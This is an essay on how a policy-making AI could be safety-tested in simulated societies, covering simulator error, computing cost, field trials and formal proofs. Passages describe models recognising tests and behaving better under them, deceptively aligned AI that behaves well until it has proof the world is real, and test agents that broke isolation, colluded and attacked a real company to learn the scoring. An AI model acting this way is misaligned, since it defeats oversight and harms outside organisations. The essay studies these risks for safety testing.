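Another approach is to correct the simulator where its errors would change the AI's choice. Cao and colleagues work with digital twins of supply chains, which tend to predict the results of common actions well and those of rare, risky actions badly. If two actions are really worth 100 and 99.5, an error of 1% can put the wrong one first. Their method adds a second program that searches for the actions whose results the simulator predicts worst and gives those errors more weight, so that the simulator improves on them. On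 three supply-chain datasets, the simulator was almost as accurate overall as one built with an earlier method, and the policies trained in it held up better when the researchers disturbed the simulated data. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes a similar method, which sets the simulator against a policy designed to exploit it.

These corrections need records of the actions concerned, so they can't help with a measure that no government has tried.

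Testers can therefore also reserve one or more simulators, preferably built by other teams using different methods, and run the finished policy in them only once. If developers retrain the AI after each failure until it passes, the reserved simulators become part of the search, and the winning policy's score is again too high.

### An AI that recognises the test

The controller in the video game had 1,088 adjustable numbers and could not tell that it was in a simulator, but a language model has been trained on text about AI tests and may recognise one. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. It is a different problem from exploiting errors. Even if the simulator correctly predicted how the country responds to every measure, the test could still give a false result if the AI chooses different measures when it thinks the country is real.

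In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed language models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model gave the test the higher likelihood 83% of the time. Human judges did so 92% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

Developers now check whether their own models recognise tests. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report released with the model, says that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with this recognition, the model sometimes behaved worse, so some of its good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, outside testers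 at Apollo Research saw so much evaluation awareness in early trials that they did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

A model can recognise a test and behave exactly as it would anyway. The trouble is that a tester can't assume so. Suppose an AI would abuse its power in a fraction p of twenty-year terms, but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a fraction q of tests. The tester then sees abuse in only

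(1 − q) × p

of the runs. If p is 10% and q is 95%, the AI fails one test in 200, and more runs would only measure that misleading figure more precisely. Earlier, 3,000 clean runs were enough to put the failure rate inside the simulator below one in a thousand. If the AI recognises 99% of the runs as tests, the same 3,000 clean runs are compatible with abuse in up to 10% of real terms.

An AI could also make the opposite mistake. If it took a real country for a simulated one, it might try a ruinous measure because it believed nobody would suffer.

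### Evidence that a simulator can't fake

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason to think that making the simulated country more convincing will help only up to a point. It describes an AI that has learned goals its developers didn't intend and understands that they would correct it if they noticed. Such an AI has a reason to behave well until the danger of correction has passed. The paper calls this *deceptive alignment*.

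An AI of this kind could behave well by default and wait for evidence that it is in the real world, so it would not need to detect the simulation. That evidence could be a fact that is easy to check but practically impossible to produce with the computing power a tester has. The AI would then pass every simulated test, however numerous or realistic the tests were, and q in the formula above would in effect be 1.

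The argument applies only if the AI has such goals and plans far ahead, and a clean record in simulation is no evidence either way. Waiting also has a disadvantage for the AI. It has to govern well in reality too for as long as it lacks proof or people can still correct it, which gives its overseers more time to watch it. Researchers can also look inside the model for hidden goals, as Anthropic's researchers looked for signs that a model recognised tests. This does not require a perfect simulation, but the methods can still miss things.

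In his 2022 essay *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Jacob Cannell proposes keeping the AI from learning that anything exists outside the simulation, instead of making the simulation indistinguishable from reality. Developers would raise AIs from scratch in sealed simulated worlds, with nothing in their training about computers, AI or simulations. The worlds could have old-fashioned technology, so that an AI would have no reason to suspect a test. Developers would watch how the AIs treat others they have power over, and keep only the designs that turn out well.

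The idea is coherent, but it fits today's systems badly. Developers train language models on huge amounts of human text, full of references to computers and AI safety, and removing every clue would be very difficult. Starting from scratch would give up most of what makes these models capable. A governing AI also has to understand the modern world. One that had ruled a simulated medieval kingdom kindly would need to learn about central banks and power grids before it could govern a real country, and in the process it would learn that AIs are tested in simulations. Cannell answers that the test evaluates the design and training method, which developers can reuse, and need not certify a particular AI. But this requires good character to survive a large change in knowledge and circumstances, and tests of any sort are least reliable across such changes.

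The simulator also has to be isolated from real systems. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. At the end of July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during wrongly configured tests going back to April. Testers of a governing AI therefore need outsiders to try to break the isolation before the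 AI runs, and to monitor it from outside while the AI runs. A digital twin needs particular care because it normally has a link for sending decisions back to the real system. During a test, one person has to cut that link and another has to check that it is cut.

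## Counting the cost of a whole-society simulation

Testing a governing AI takes thousands of runs, and if the simulated citizens are language models, every decision they make costs money. A few assumptions are enough to estimate the total cost.

### The computing bill

Language models process text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and most providers charge by the token. Suppose a tester simulates all eight billion people on Earth, each of them makes 20 decisions a day, and each decision takes 500 tokens. One simulated year then uses

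8 × 10⁹ × 20 × 365 × 500 ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁶ tokens.

At $0.07 per million tokens, one simulated year costs about $2 billion. A twenty-year run costs about $41 billion, and 1,000 such runs cost $41 trillion, roughly a third of what the world economy produces in a year.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a check on the price in *S²-MAS*, which put 24 million household decisions through a small language model, using about 530 tokens for each. The job took 14 data-centre chips just under four hours, or 56 chip-hours. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, that is $0.0088 per million tokens, about an eighth of the first price. But this model has only 421 million parameters, and it picks from a list of options instead of generating text. A large model that reasons in words costs far more. At $1 per million tokens, simulating the whole world would cost $584 trillion.

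The table starts with the whole world and makes the simulation smaller step by step. Every row covers 1,000 runs of twenty years.

| Simulation | Tokens | Cost at $0.07 per million | Cost at $0.0088 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight billion people, 20 decisions a day each | 5.8 × 10²⁰ | $41 trillion | $5.1 trillion |
| One country of 10 million people | 7.3 × 10¹⁷ | $51 billion | $6.4 billion |
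| The same country, one decision a month each | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | $84 million | $11 million |
| The same, with one agent for every hundred people | 1.2 × 10¹³ | $840,000 | $105,000 |

The price matters less than the size of the population and the number of decisions. Simulating one country instead of the world divides the cost by 800, and simulating one decision a month instead of 20 a day divides it by about 600. Longer prompts raise the cost. The interview transcripts that Park and colleagues used to imitate real people average 6,500 words, or very roughly 8,500 tokens, so including one in every prompt would multiply the cost by about 17.

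Each saving also removes detail from the test. Monthly decisions may be enough for household budgets, but an epidemic depends on whom people meet each day. One agent per hundred people gives good averages, but a group of 500 people, such as the managers of a country's largest banks, shrinks to five agents.

Computing time is also a limit. At the speed Li and colleagues measured, the full simulation in the first row would take a million chips about 290 years.

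### Billions of simple agents

Agents that follow fixed rules need much less computing power. *A Distributed Platform for Global-Scale Agent-Based Models of Disease Transmission* (Parker and Epstein, 2011) describes a platform that held more than six billion agents in a computer's memory at once. Its model of an epidemic among 300 million Americans ran in about twenty minutes.

They got this speed by simulating only the people who were contagious or had symptoms. Parker and Epstein compare an epidemic to a row of six billion dominoes, where a program needs to follow only the few that are falling at any moment. When a sick agent meets relatives, colleagues or strangers, the program looks up those people and works out whether they catch the disease. It ignores everyone else, because a healthy person who meets no sick people can't affect the epidemic.

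A simulation of an economy can't use that shortcut, because healthy people still shop, work and pay rent every day, and all of that affects someone else's income. The agents in the epidemic model also behaved simply, mainly following a timetable of contacts that changed when they fell ill or a school closed. Kitson (2026), in *Scaling Agent-Based Epidemic Diffusion on HPC Clusters*, still describes the behaviour in existing large simulations as relatively simple, with most of the complexity in the data. Parker and Epstein presented a platform for building models and expressly did not claim to have validated their example, a swine flu epidemic.

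### What 12 million households leave out

The households in Li and colleagues' experiment fall between these simple agents and full simulated people. The researchers built records of 500 million fictional Chinese households from survey data and drew 12 million for the test. Each household could put off a 20,000-yuan purchase, borrow half the price or borrow all of it. It then made the same choice in a separate scenario with a price and credit limit of 30,000 yuan. An ordinary accounting program calculated the household's cash and debts for the next twelve months in each scenario.

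This produced 288 million monthly records but only 24 million decisions. In the simulation of eight billion people making 20 decisions a day, 24 million decisions would cover about 13 seconds of simulated time.

The households also had no effect on one another, and nobody changed jobs, received a transfer or saw the value of their assets change. If millions of real households borrowed to buy cars, prices might rise, carmakers might hire, and banks might run short of money to lend. Because the simulation left out such effects, adding more households made the average more precise without making the result any more like a society.

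On survey questions it had not seen in training, the model gave the household's real answer 74.6% of the time, only slightly better than the 71.8% scored by always choosing the most common answer to each question. All 2.4 million simulated households headed by someone aged 65 or over put off the purchase in both scenarios, which Li and colleagues say needs checking against real demand. In a smaller trial based on 207 survey records, raising the price and credit limit by half increased average spending by 17,148 yuan with English prompts but only 1,194 yuan with Chinese ones.

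A separate experiment came closer to the work of a governing AI. Li and colleagues had larger models simulate the monthly spending of 1,060 real households around October 2018, when China cut its income tax. The best model's average error in predicting a household's yearly spending was about 2% smaller than the error from assuming that spending stayed at its pre-reform level. They then ran the model with and without the tax cut, which was worth 221 yuan to the average household over the rest of the year. Although this model made the most accurate forecasts, its estimate of the tax cut's effect was the least plausible. Its simulated households spent 904 yuan less with the cut, while those in a second model spent 503 yuan more and a standard economic model predicted an increase of 250 yuan.

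### Why one run is never enough

A single run shows what happens under one setting of the simulator's parameters, and many of those parameters are uncertain. A *sensitivity analysis* measures how much each one affects the result. Suppose the simulator has k uncertain parameters, such as how strongly people respond to taxes or how fast a disease spreads. In the standard method, the tester draws N random settings of all the parameters, then another N, and runs the simulator on both lists. For each parameter in turn, the tester then copies the first list, replaces only that parameter's values with those from the second list, and runs the N altered settings. The total is

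2N + kN = N(k + 2) runs.

The influence of parameter i, including its interactions with the others, is then approximately

Tᵢ = (1/2N) × Σⱼ ( f(Aⱼ) − f(Aⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾) )² / V,

where f is the result of a run, such as unemployment in year twenty, Aⱼ is the j-th setting in the first list, and Aⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the same setting with parameter i replaced. V is the variance of the results across all settings. If Tᵢ is close to zero, the tester can stop worrying about that parameter.

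With 100 uncertain parameters and an N of 1,000, this takes 102,000 runs. Imperial College's COVID-19 model had about 900 parameters, so a full analysis would take 902,000. Repeating each setting ten times with different random events would multiply these numbers by ten. At $0.07 per million tokens, 102,000 twenty-year runs would cost about $86 million for the smallest simulation in the table and $4,200 trillion for the largest. These runs test one policy, and if the developers retrain the AI, the tester has to repeat many of them.

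Testers can reduce the computation needed by screening out unimportant parameters first, or by fitting a fast statistical approximation to a few thousand full runs. These approximations work best where results change smoothly, so they are least reliable near the sudden collapses that safety testers are looking for.

On a fixed budget, more detail therefore means fewer runs. For example, $84 million buys 1,000 runs with ten million agents or 100,000 runs with a hundred thousand agents. Only the second option comes close to the number of runs the sensitivity analysis needs. Puy and Saltelli (2022) warn in *Mind the hubris* that very detailed models often become too expensive for such analysis, and that their estimates then look more precise than they are.

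### Does detail buy accuracy?

Doubts about large social models are old. In *Requiem for Large-Scale Models* (1973), the American planner Douglass Lee criticized the computer models of whole cities that planners had built in the 1960s. His criticisms included that the models tried to do too much at once, needed enormous amounts of data, were too complicated to understand, and cost too much.

Puy and Saltelli explain that added detail can make a model's estimates more uncertain because each new parameter has its own error and can interact with the others. The number of possible interactions among k parameters is 2ᵏ − k − 1, which is 4 for three parameters and 1,013 for ten. They cite work by Puy and colleagues from the same year, which found that models with more uncertain parameters and structures tend to have interactions involving more parameters at once, and these can widen the range of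 results. Extreme combinations also become a larger share of the possible settings as parameters are added. If each parameter runs from 0 to 1, the possible settings of three parameters form a cube, and the corners outside the largest ball that fits inside it make up nearly half its volume. With ten parameters, the corners make up 99.7%.

Suppose the yearly cost of a new benefit is the product of five quantities, such as the number of people eligible and the share who apply, and each is uncertain by 20%. If the errors are independent, the cost is uncertain by about 45% (20% × √5). If a model treated four of the quantities as fixed, the calculated uncertainty would be only 20%.

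However, the simpler model in this example is no more accurate, because it fixes four quantities that are just as uncertain in reality. A wide range can reflect that uncertainty better. Extra detail makes a model worse when modellers have to guess the new numbers but already have a good direct measurement of the total, for instance from a similar benefit the government ran before. A governing AI's newest measures would often have no such history, so leaving out the detail wouldn't solve the problem either.

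Larger models also contain more programming errors. Puy and Saltelli report that global climate models average about 500,000 lines of code, and that commercial software has between 1 and 25 errors per thousand lines. At those rates, a climate model would contain 500 to 12,500 errors. Most may be harmless. But if a program of only 20,000 lines has ten errors per thousand, a run uses half the code, and one error in ten noticeably changes the results, each run would contain about ten serious errors.

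In *Seven Problems with Massive Simulation Models for Policy Decision-Making*, the philosopher Grüne-Yanoff compares three models of a smallpox attack. The simplest has ten million identical people who are all equally likely to meet one another. It predicts 560 deaths if everybody is vaccinated, and 110,000 if officials instead trace and vaccinate the contacts of infected people. The second model is an invented town of 6,000 or 50,000 people who go to work, school and hospital. There, tracing contacts and isolating patients in hospital kept an outbreak that began with a single case to fewer than 48 cases on average. The third model simulates 1.5 million people in Portland, Oregon, moving between about 181,000 locations. It also supports tracing, if officials act quickly.

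The models aren't directly comparable, because the first and third start with 1,000 infected people and the town starts with one. Still, the advice changed when modellers included who meets whom, even in the small invented town, and the far greater detail of the Portland model did not change it again.

Much of that detail also rested on guesses. The census showed where people lived and worked, but not how close they came to each other, so the modellers made assumptions they called "nothing more than reasonable guesses". Nobody knew whether infected people would stay at home either, so the modellers tried three possibilities, and the results depended strongly on which one they used. Grüne-Yanoff points out that a small model could have done the same. He also warns that officials may trust a detailed model because it looks familiar, and that the parts of a large model interact so much that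 nobody can tell which of them produced a result.

Grüne-Yanoff's objection that officials may learn little about cities in general from Portland's rivers and bus routes matters less here, because someone testing a governing AI wants to know about one particular country. He also accepts that some massive models support decisions well, and argues only against preferring them as a rule. For a governing AI, his position suggests using several small models, each built for one question, and adding detail where a sensitivity analysis shows that it would change the answer.

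Even so, large projects have remained attractive. FuturICT, a European research consortium, asked the EU for about €1 billion over ten years for a programme that included a "Living Earth Simulator", meant to model social and economic life worldwide. In 2013 the European Commission gave its two flagship grants to research on graphene and the human brain instead. Puy and Saltelli see a similar ambition in Destination Earth, which received funding, though its digital twins simulate weather and climate, not whole societies.

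### Would more capable AI remove the limit?

Some people expect far more capable AI to make accurate simulation possible. *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, an essay by the journalist Timothy B. Lee in Understanding AI, quotes a reader, Isaac King, who argues that the real world, like chess, follows relatively simple deterministic rules, which are the laws of physics. He reasons that an AI could therefore simulate the physical world and learn from the simulation, much as chess programs learn by playing against themselves.

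Nobody could simulate a country atom by atom, but a more modest version of King's argument is harder to dismiss. A very capable AI could find shortcuts that human modellers have missed, write the code with fewer errors, and design surveys and experiments to settle the most important unknowns. Machine learning has already improved weather forecasts by getting more out of existing records.

Such an AI might well remove the limit on computing. If the cost of a simulated decision fell by a factor of a million, the $41 trillion test would cost $41 million. The table shows that cheaper agents and better sampling could achieve part of that reduction.

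A shortage of data is harder to overcome. In an example from Understanding AI, a Chinese AI planning an invasion of Taiwan would need to know where the defenders' troops were and how good their morale was, which it could not work out from physics. Similarly, designers of a simulated rocket must know how rockets fail before they can decide which details to include. The essay also cites Waymo, which by 2021 had driven 20 billion miles in simulation and 20 million on real roads, yet still had trouble with situations such as a police officer directing traffic. Waymo's later safety record weakens the suggestion that practice in simulation leaves cars short of human ability. But the company also collected far more real driving data in that time, which supports the essay's main point that good simulators depend on real data.

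Li and colleagues ran a small test of whether a more capable model can do without such data. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and their own small model the same 14,441 survey questions about households. Astra matched the real answers 69.3% of the time and the small model 74.7%, presumably because they had trained the small model on 2.9 million similar answers. The gap was only about one point on a measure that gives rare answers more weight, and Astra ran at a low reasoning setting. Even so, general ability did not make up for missing data about these households. A more capable AI would also still have to wait for slow evidence, such as the effect of a school reform on wages fifteen years later.

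Even a perfect simulator would need validation, because people would need a reason to believe it was perfect. If the AI under test or a closely related one had built the simulator, it could have included errors that made the tested AI's policies look good. The less of its work human experts could follow, the harder such errors would be to find.

More capable AI would also make society harder to simulate. By the time anyone considers letting an AI govern, banks, firms and households may rely on AI systems as complex as the one being tested. Human behaviour sometimes averages out into simple patterns, but the only way to predict what an advanced AI will do may be to run it. If a million firms each use an AI that needs as much computing as the governing AI, simulating a year of that economy would take about a million times the computing that the governing AI uses in a year.

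These systems would also try to predict each other. Suppose that before each large loan, a bank's AI considers 100 possible responses by the governing AI and 100 possible replies by the bank to each response. Reproducing that one decision takes 10,000 simulated steps, and each further round of prediction multiplies the number by 100. Real systems would stop after a few rounds to save computing, and the simulator would have to stop at the same point, because stopping earlier or later could change the loan.

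An AI is software, so a tester with the owner's permission could put an exact copy of it into the simulation, whereas a simulated person is always an approximation. This would work for the systems in use on the day of the test, but a twenty-year test also needs the systems that firms will be using in year fifteen, which nobody has built yet.

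## Combining an imperfect simulator with trials on real people

Some evidence about a new measure can only come from trying it on real people, but trials are slow and can do harm. A tester therefore needs to know which of a simulator's errors a trial would correct. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) study this question in *Mind the Sim-to-Real Gap & Think Like a Scientist* for a planner who has a simulator and can also run field experiments.

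### What a randomised trial can correct

Modellers fit simulators to records of what officials did, and officials usually had reasons for their choices. Suppose a health department sent its HIV-testing vans only to neighbourhoods with many infections. The records would show that the vans found many cases, but not how many they would have found elsewhere. Statisticians call this *confounding*, which means that something missing from the records, here the true level of infection, influenced both the action and the result. More records of the same kind can't separate the effect of the vans from the effect of the infection level.

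In *A Two-Stage Simulation Framework for Evaluating AI Policy Recommendations*, Abdollahi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) trained an AI to manage a pandemic. Using data from 186 countries, it learned to choose a combination of lockdown and travel restrictions each week. After 100 simulated weeks, it scored about 12.5% on a measure that counts infections, deaths and recoveries but not economic costs, while governments' actual choices scored 9.5%. The AI never chose a strict lockdown, which may be good advice or may result from confounding. If governments imposed strict lockdowns mainly when infections were soaring, those lockdowns would look bad in the data even if they worked. Abdollahi and colleagues limit their claim to their simplified model, and nobody has tried the policy on a real population.

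A randomised trial removes confounding because a lottery decides who gets the measure. To work out how much this helps, Parikh and colleagues extend the simulation lemma, which turns a simulator's step error into a ceiling on the error in a policy's total score. They split the step error ε into two parts,

ε ≤ εʰ + εᵐ.

The part εʰ comes from the historical records and covers confounding and any change in hidden conditions since officials collected the data. A randomised trial can measure εʰ for every action and situation it includes. The part εᵐ is the difference between the simulator and what a perfect modeller would have learned from unlimited records of the same kind. It can arise, for instance, because the simulator's equations have the wrong form. Parikh and colleagues conclude that no further interaction with the real world reduces εᵐ. This is true as long as the equations stay fixed,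 but modellers can write new ones if a trial contradicts the old, though they may not be able to work out the right equations from the trial's results.

In the earlier example of monthly decisions, a step error of 0.01 allowed the simulator to be wrong by up to 33% of the maximum value. A perfect trial of every action in every situation would lower that limit to 9% if εʰ accounts for 0.008 of the step error, but only to 28% if it accounts for 0.002. Whether to experiment therefore depends on the source of the error as well as its size.

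Real trials also leave random error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. In one of the two economic models that fitted every past recession, a tax rise worth 1% of GDP cut output by 1.5%, and in the other by 0.5%. Suppose 100 towns join a trial, half of them are chosen by lottery for a tax rise, and growth normally varies between towns by about 3 percentage points. The measured effect would have a standard error of 0.6 points, too large to tell the models apart reliably. With 400 towns the error would fall to 0.3 points, which is small enough, provided that a local tax rise affects a town as a national one would.

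### Errors that experience never corrects

An AI could also skip the trial, start governing and update its simulator as results came in. This *passive learning* gradually corrects errors about situations that the AI's policy already leads to. But if the simulator wrongly predicts that an action isn't worth taking, the AI never takes it or collects the data that would correct the prediction. For example, if the simulator predicted that higher benefits would ruin the job market, the AI would keep benefits low and, even after twenty years, have no data that tested the prediction.

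Parikh and colleagues prove this with a constructed example, a chain of steps in which the simulator is right about everything except the reward at the end, which it underestimates. The loss does not shrink however long a passive learner runs. They prove similar results for several common learning methods under certain conditions, but whether every passive learner has this weakness is still unknown.

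Their HIV case study, which uses invented data, shows the same problem in a spatial setting. Eight testing teams work each day in a grid of 40 cells, divided in two by a wall with one gap. The simulator is built from clinic records on one side of the wall. It estimates that 2% of people are infected in a cluster on the other side, where the true figure is 30%. Teams also have to spend three days building relationships there before testing produces results, so a shorter visit finds nothing.

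After 400 days, the passive learner, which seldom sent a team through the gap, had found 58.1% as many cases as a planner who knew the true infection rates. Thompson sampling, which repeatedly picks one plausible version of the world at random and acts as if it were true, reached 76.9%. The researchers' method reached 85.2% and contained the outbreak within 30 days. It calculates how much an error about each place would change the value of the overall plan, and sends teams where better information would matter most. The method needed the simulator to be roughly right about how places connect, but it worked even though the simulator's infection rate across the wall was fifteen times too low.

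The other case study concerns five vending machines. The simulator captures less than half of true demand at two of them. This error doesn't show up in the sales figures, because a sold-out machine doesn't record the customers who leave with nothing. The table shows each strategy's earnings as a percentage of what an operator who knew the true demand would have earned.

| Strategy | 100 days | 400 days | 800 days | 1,600 days |
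|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the simulator | 89.0% | 66.8% | 48.6% | 37.7% |
| Learn passively | 89.0% | 75.6% | 66.8% | 70.7% |
| Experiment first, then use the results | 76.6% | 68.5% | 68.8% | 75.3% |

Experiments cost money at first and took between 400 and 800 days to recover it. For a governing AI that makes one decision a month, 800 decisions would take about 67 years. The break-even point depends on the example, but an AI that decides rarely will generally have fewer chances to benefit from what it learns.

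A later version of the paper, *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, makes a more cautious case for experiments. It compares strategies across many simulated fleets of vending machines. When mistakes were cheap, extra data added almost nothing. When mistakes were expensive and demand had shifted widely in ways that ordinary sales didn't reveal, experiments with a fixed budget typically earned 72% more than the unchanged policy, and passive learning earned 51% more. Where nothing had changed, the experiments cost about 2% of earnings, whereas Thompson sampling, which did well in the HIV example, lost 87–96%. A fixed budget for experiments matters even more for a government, because the losses fall on people who may not have agreed to take part.

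The later version also found that, in the setting where experiments helped most, choosing tests by their simulated benefit was no better than choosing them at random from the same list. The simulator was still useful for deciding whether to test at all and for estimating the cost. Simulated people might also improve a trial's design. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a program that runs a planned study on 50 simulated participants and then criticises the plan, so that researchers can fix unclear questions before recruiting anyone.

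### A redistribution rule that players voted on

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) took an AI's policy from simulation to real people and let them judge it. The game has four players and ten rounds. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same amount, from 2 to 10 coins depending on the group. All four decide how much to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the players.

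The researchers first recorded people playing and voting, and trained neural networks to imitate them. An AI then searched for the rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players. New groups of people played under the AI's rule and a rival rule, then voted on which to use for a final round with real money at stake. The researchers used data from these games to improve the simulated players and repeated the process.

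| Rival rule | Share of votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal payments to everyone | 66.2% |
| Payments in proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Payments in proportion to the fraction of their own coins that players contributed | 54.5% |
| A rule that an AI learned from purely self-interested simulated players | 57.2% |
| Decisions by trained human referees | 63.3% |

The first three comparisons involved 2,508 people. In the most unequal groups, the AI's rule got 47.4% of the votes against the third rival, which was not reliably different from an even split. The AI's winning rule mostly paid players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. Because the AI had no memory, people can also inspect its rule in a single chart that shows what it pays for every combination of contributions. Nobody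 could intuitively explain the tax schedules of the AI Economist.

The comparison with self-interested simulated players is the most useful for a tester. In unequal groups, the AI trained with them learned to pay the three poorer players and neglect the richest, which should have won the vote three to one. But the richest player soon stopped contributing, which left less money for everyone, and people preferred the other rule. The AI had learned from a wrong model of human behaviour, which only a trial with humans exposed.

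Votes also give the AI a score that comes from the people it affects instead of from a formula the researchers chose. But a majority can vote for a rule that exploits a minority. In this game, the richest player could respond by withholding coins, while a poor or disabled minority in a real country may have nothing to withhold.

The game also differs from a country in ways that may have shaped the rule. *Deep mechanism design*, a later review that covers the same experiments, notes that when all players started equal, the AI paid generous contributors extra, presumably to teach players quickly that contributing paid off, because nobody had told them the rule. Players had only ten rounds to learn, whereas citizens would have years and could also organise, move away or look for loopholes.

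### From laboratory to country

A cautious government could introduce a governing AI in stages, letting it govern a larger population only after it had done well with a smaller one. Each stage would provide evidence that the previous one couldn't, but none would cover everything.

| Stage | What it adds | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Real people making choices for real money, with many repetitions | Effects on saving, careers and families |
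| Town | Real incomes and public services, over several years | Effects on national wages, prices and interest rates |
| Region | Effects that spread between neighbouring towns | National borrowing, the currency and foreign trade; a region can also get help from the rest of the country in a crisis |
| Country | The whole economy | What would have happened without the AI |

A small trial can be accurate about its participants and still mislead a government about the country. Suppose 10,000 people are looking for work and firms fill 1,000 jobs a month, so each person has a 10% chance of being hired that month. An AI offers coaching to 100 of them, chosen by lottery, which makes them one and a half times as likely to be hired as the others. In the first month, 14.9% of the coached people find work, compared with 9.95% of the others.

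The trial therefore finds that coaching raises the chance of a job by 5 percentage points. At that rate, coaching all 10,000 people should produce 500 extra hires a month. But if firms still have only 1,000 jobs to fill, everyone's chance goes back to 10%, and the programme produces no extra hires. In the trial, the coached people had taken jobs that others would have got. Those losses were spread over 9,900 people, whose chances fell by only 0.05 points each, so the trial could hardly have detected them.

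Recruiting more participants in the same way would not solve this if they were still a small share of all jobseekers. A better trial would coach 10% of jobseekers in some towns and 90% in others, and check whether uncoached people did worse where coaching was common. The small trial measures how much coaching improves one person's chances, and researchers could use that result in a simulated economy with a limited number of jobs to estimate what happens when everyone is coached. The government would still need evidence on whether firms create more jobs when applicants are better prepared.

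Slow effects are also hard to test in stages. If developers waited 15 years at each of the town, regional and national stages to see how a school reform changes wages, the trial would take 45 years, and they would have replaced the AI many times by then. A trial also can't show how families would respond to a permanent tax cut if they know the cut will end with the trial.

The hardest thing to test in stages is how the AI behaves once it has more power. In a town, it works under national laws and courts, and a council can switch it off. The deceptively aligned AI described earlier would therefore produce the same record there as an AI that would behave well without those checks, and an AI that recognises tests may also recognise that it is being tried out. Its behaviour could also change without hidden goals, because officials who once checked its decisions may lose the skill or the habit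 after it has been right for years.

Governments could reduce this problem by never handing certain powers to the AI. If courts, elections and the ability to shut the system down stay outside its control at every stage, the trial will more closely resemble full deployment. This works only if the AI can't influence those institutions indirectly, for instance through their budgets.

### Choosing a policy that survives many models

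Several models will still be plausible after the trials. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the research organisation RAND developed a method for such cases, *robust decision making*, and described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts test each candidate plan against many plausible futures without first agreeing on how likely each one is. They identify the conditions in which a promising plan fails, change the plan and test it again. They aim to find a plan that does tolerably well across all the futures.

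One way to compare plans is by *regret*, which is how far a plan falls short of the best available plan in the same model. Suppose an AI has three plans for a recession, and economists can't choose between models A and B.

| Plan | Score in model A | Score in model B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large tax cut | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Small tax cut, with more spending if unemployment reaches 8% | 85 | 75 | 15 |
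| Spending only | 60 | 80 | 40 |

The middle plan is never the best, but its score is always close to the best. Using regret also avoids a weakness of adversarial training, which judges each plan by its worst score. If economists added a third model in which every plan scored between 5 and 10, that model alone would determine which plan had the best worst score, even though the plans hardly differ in it. Regret in that model would be at most 5, so the middle plan would still be chosen under the regret rule.

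Like adversarial training, robust decision making can't protect against a future that no model includes, and an AI that searches millions of plans may still exploit errors the models share. People therefore need to keep looking for models in which the plan fails. The most valuable result of testing a governing AI's plan this way may be the list of conditions in which the plan fails, because officials can watch for those conditions and agree in advance on how to respond.

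### Proving safety relative to a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes a stricter standard than testing. It has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification in that world model. For a governing AI with policy π, the claim might be that

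P(unemployment passes 15% within twenty years | m, π) ≤ 0.001

for every world m that the model allows. Thousands of simulated runs can only sample those worlds, whereas a proof covers all of them.

The proof holds only if the real country lies within the model. If experts think there is a 5% chance that it doesn't, the risk of disaster could be as high as 5.1%, and almost all of that risk would come from the case the proof doesn't cover.

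Under the proposal, a world model can allow for a wide range of outcomes instead of predicting exactly what will happen, so the guarantee holds if the truth lies anywhere in that range. The model's assumptions are explicit, so experts can look for missing ones before the AI acts. A monitor could then compare events with the model and transfer control to a simpler, safer system if they stopped matching.

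These answers are more convincing for machines than for societies. Engineers can often set firm bounds on how a power grid will behave. A model broad enough to include everything a society might do could allow so many disasters that no policy would pass the test. Returning control to human officials would help only if someone noticed the mismatch before serious harm occurred and the officials could still do the job.

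In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to develop this approach. Its planned applications were bounded systems such as electricity grids, not national government.

### Where simulation has helped officials

Officials have already found simulated people useful for a much smaller problem. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes 16 months of work with a university's emergency-preparedness team. The researchers first simulated 100 students spreading misinformation online during a lockdown. The officials doubted that this simulation was useful, because many of the real conversations would happen in private channels, so nobody could check the simulation against them.

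The project moved to the university's annual graduation ceremony, which anyone can watch. The officials pointed out that an early version with 500 simulated students lacked aisles, volunteers and people with limited mobility. A version with 3,000 agents included them, and the officials used recordings of this simulation to train volunteers for the ceremony in May 2025.

At the ceremony, the researchers saw that they had left families, who made up more than half of the crowd, out of the simulation. Students went to find their relatives, and the worst congestion formed near the family seats. The officials had therefore trained volunteers with a simulation that lacked the main cause of the congestion. The final version had about 13,000 agents, including families. A language model made the agents' decisions and wrote their messages, while fixed rules controlled how they walked.

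In a simulated storm, moving the volunteers made little difference, but opening an unused exit in the north-west corner cut the time to evacuate 80% of the crowd by 23%. The proposal to open the exit went to a feasibility review. The officials adopted proposals to train volunteers to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones, and to use different procedures for different emergencies.

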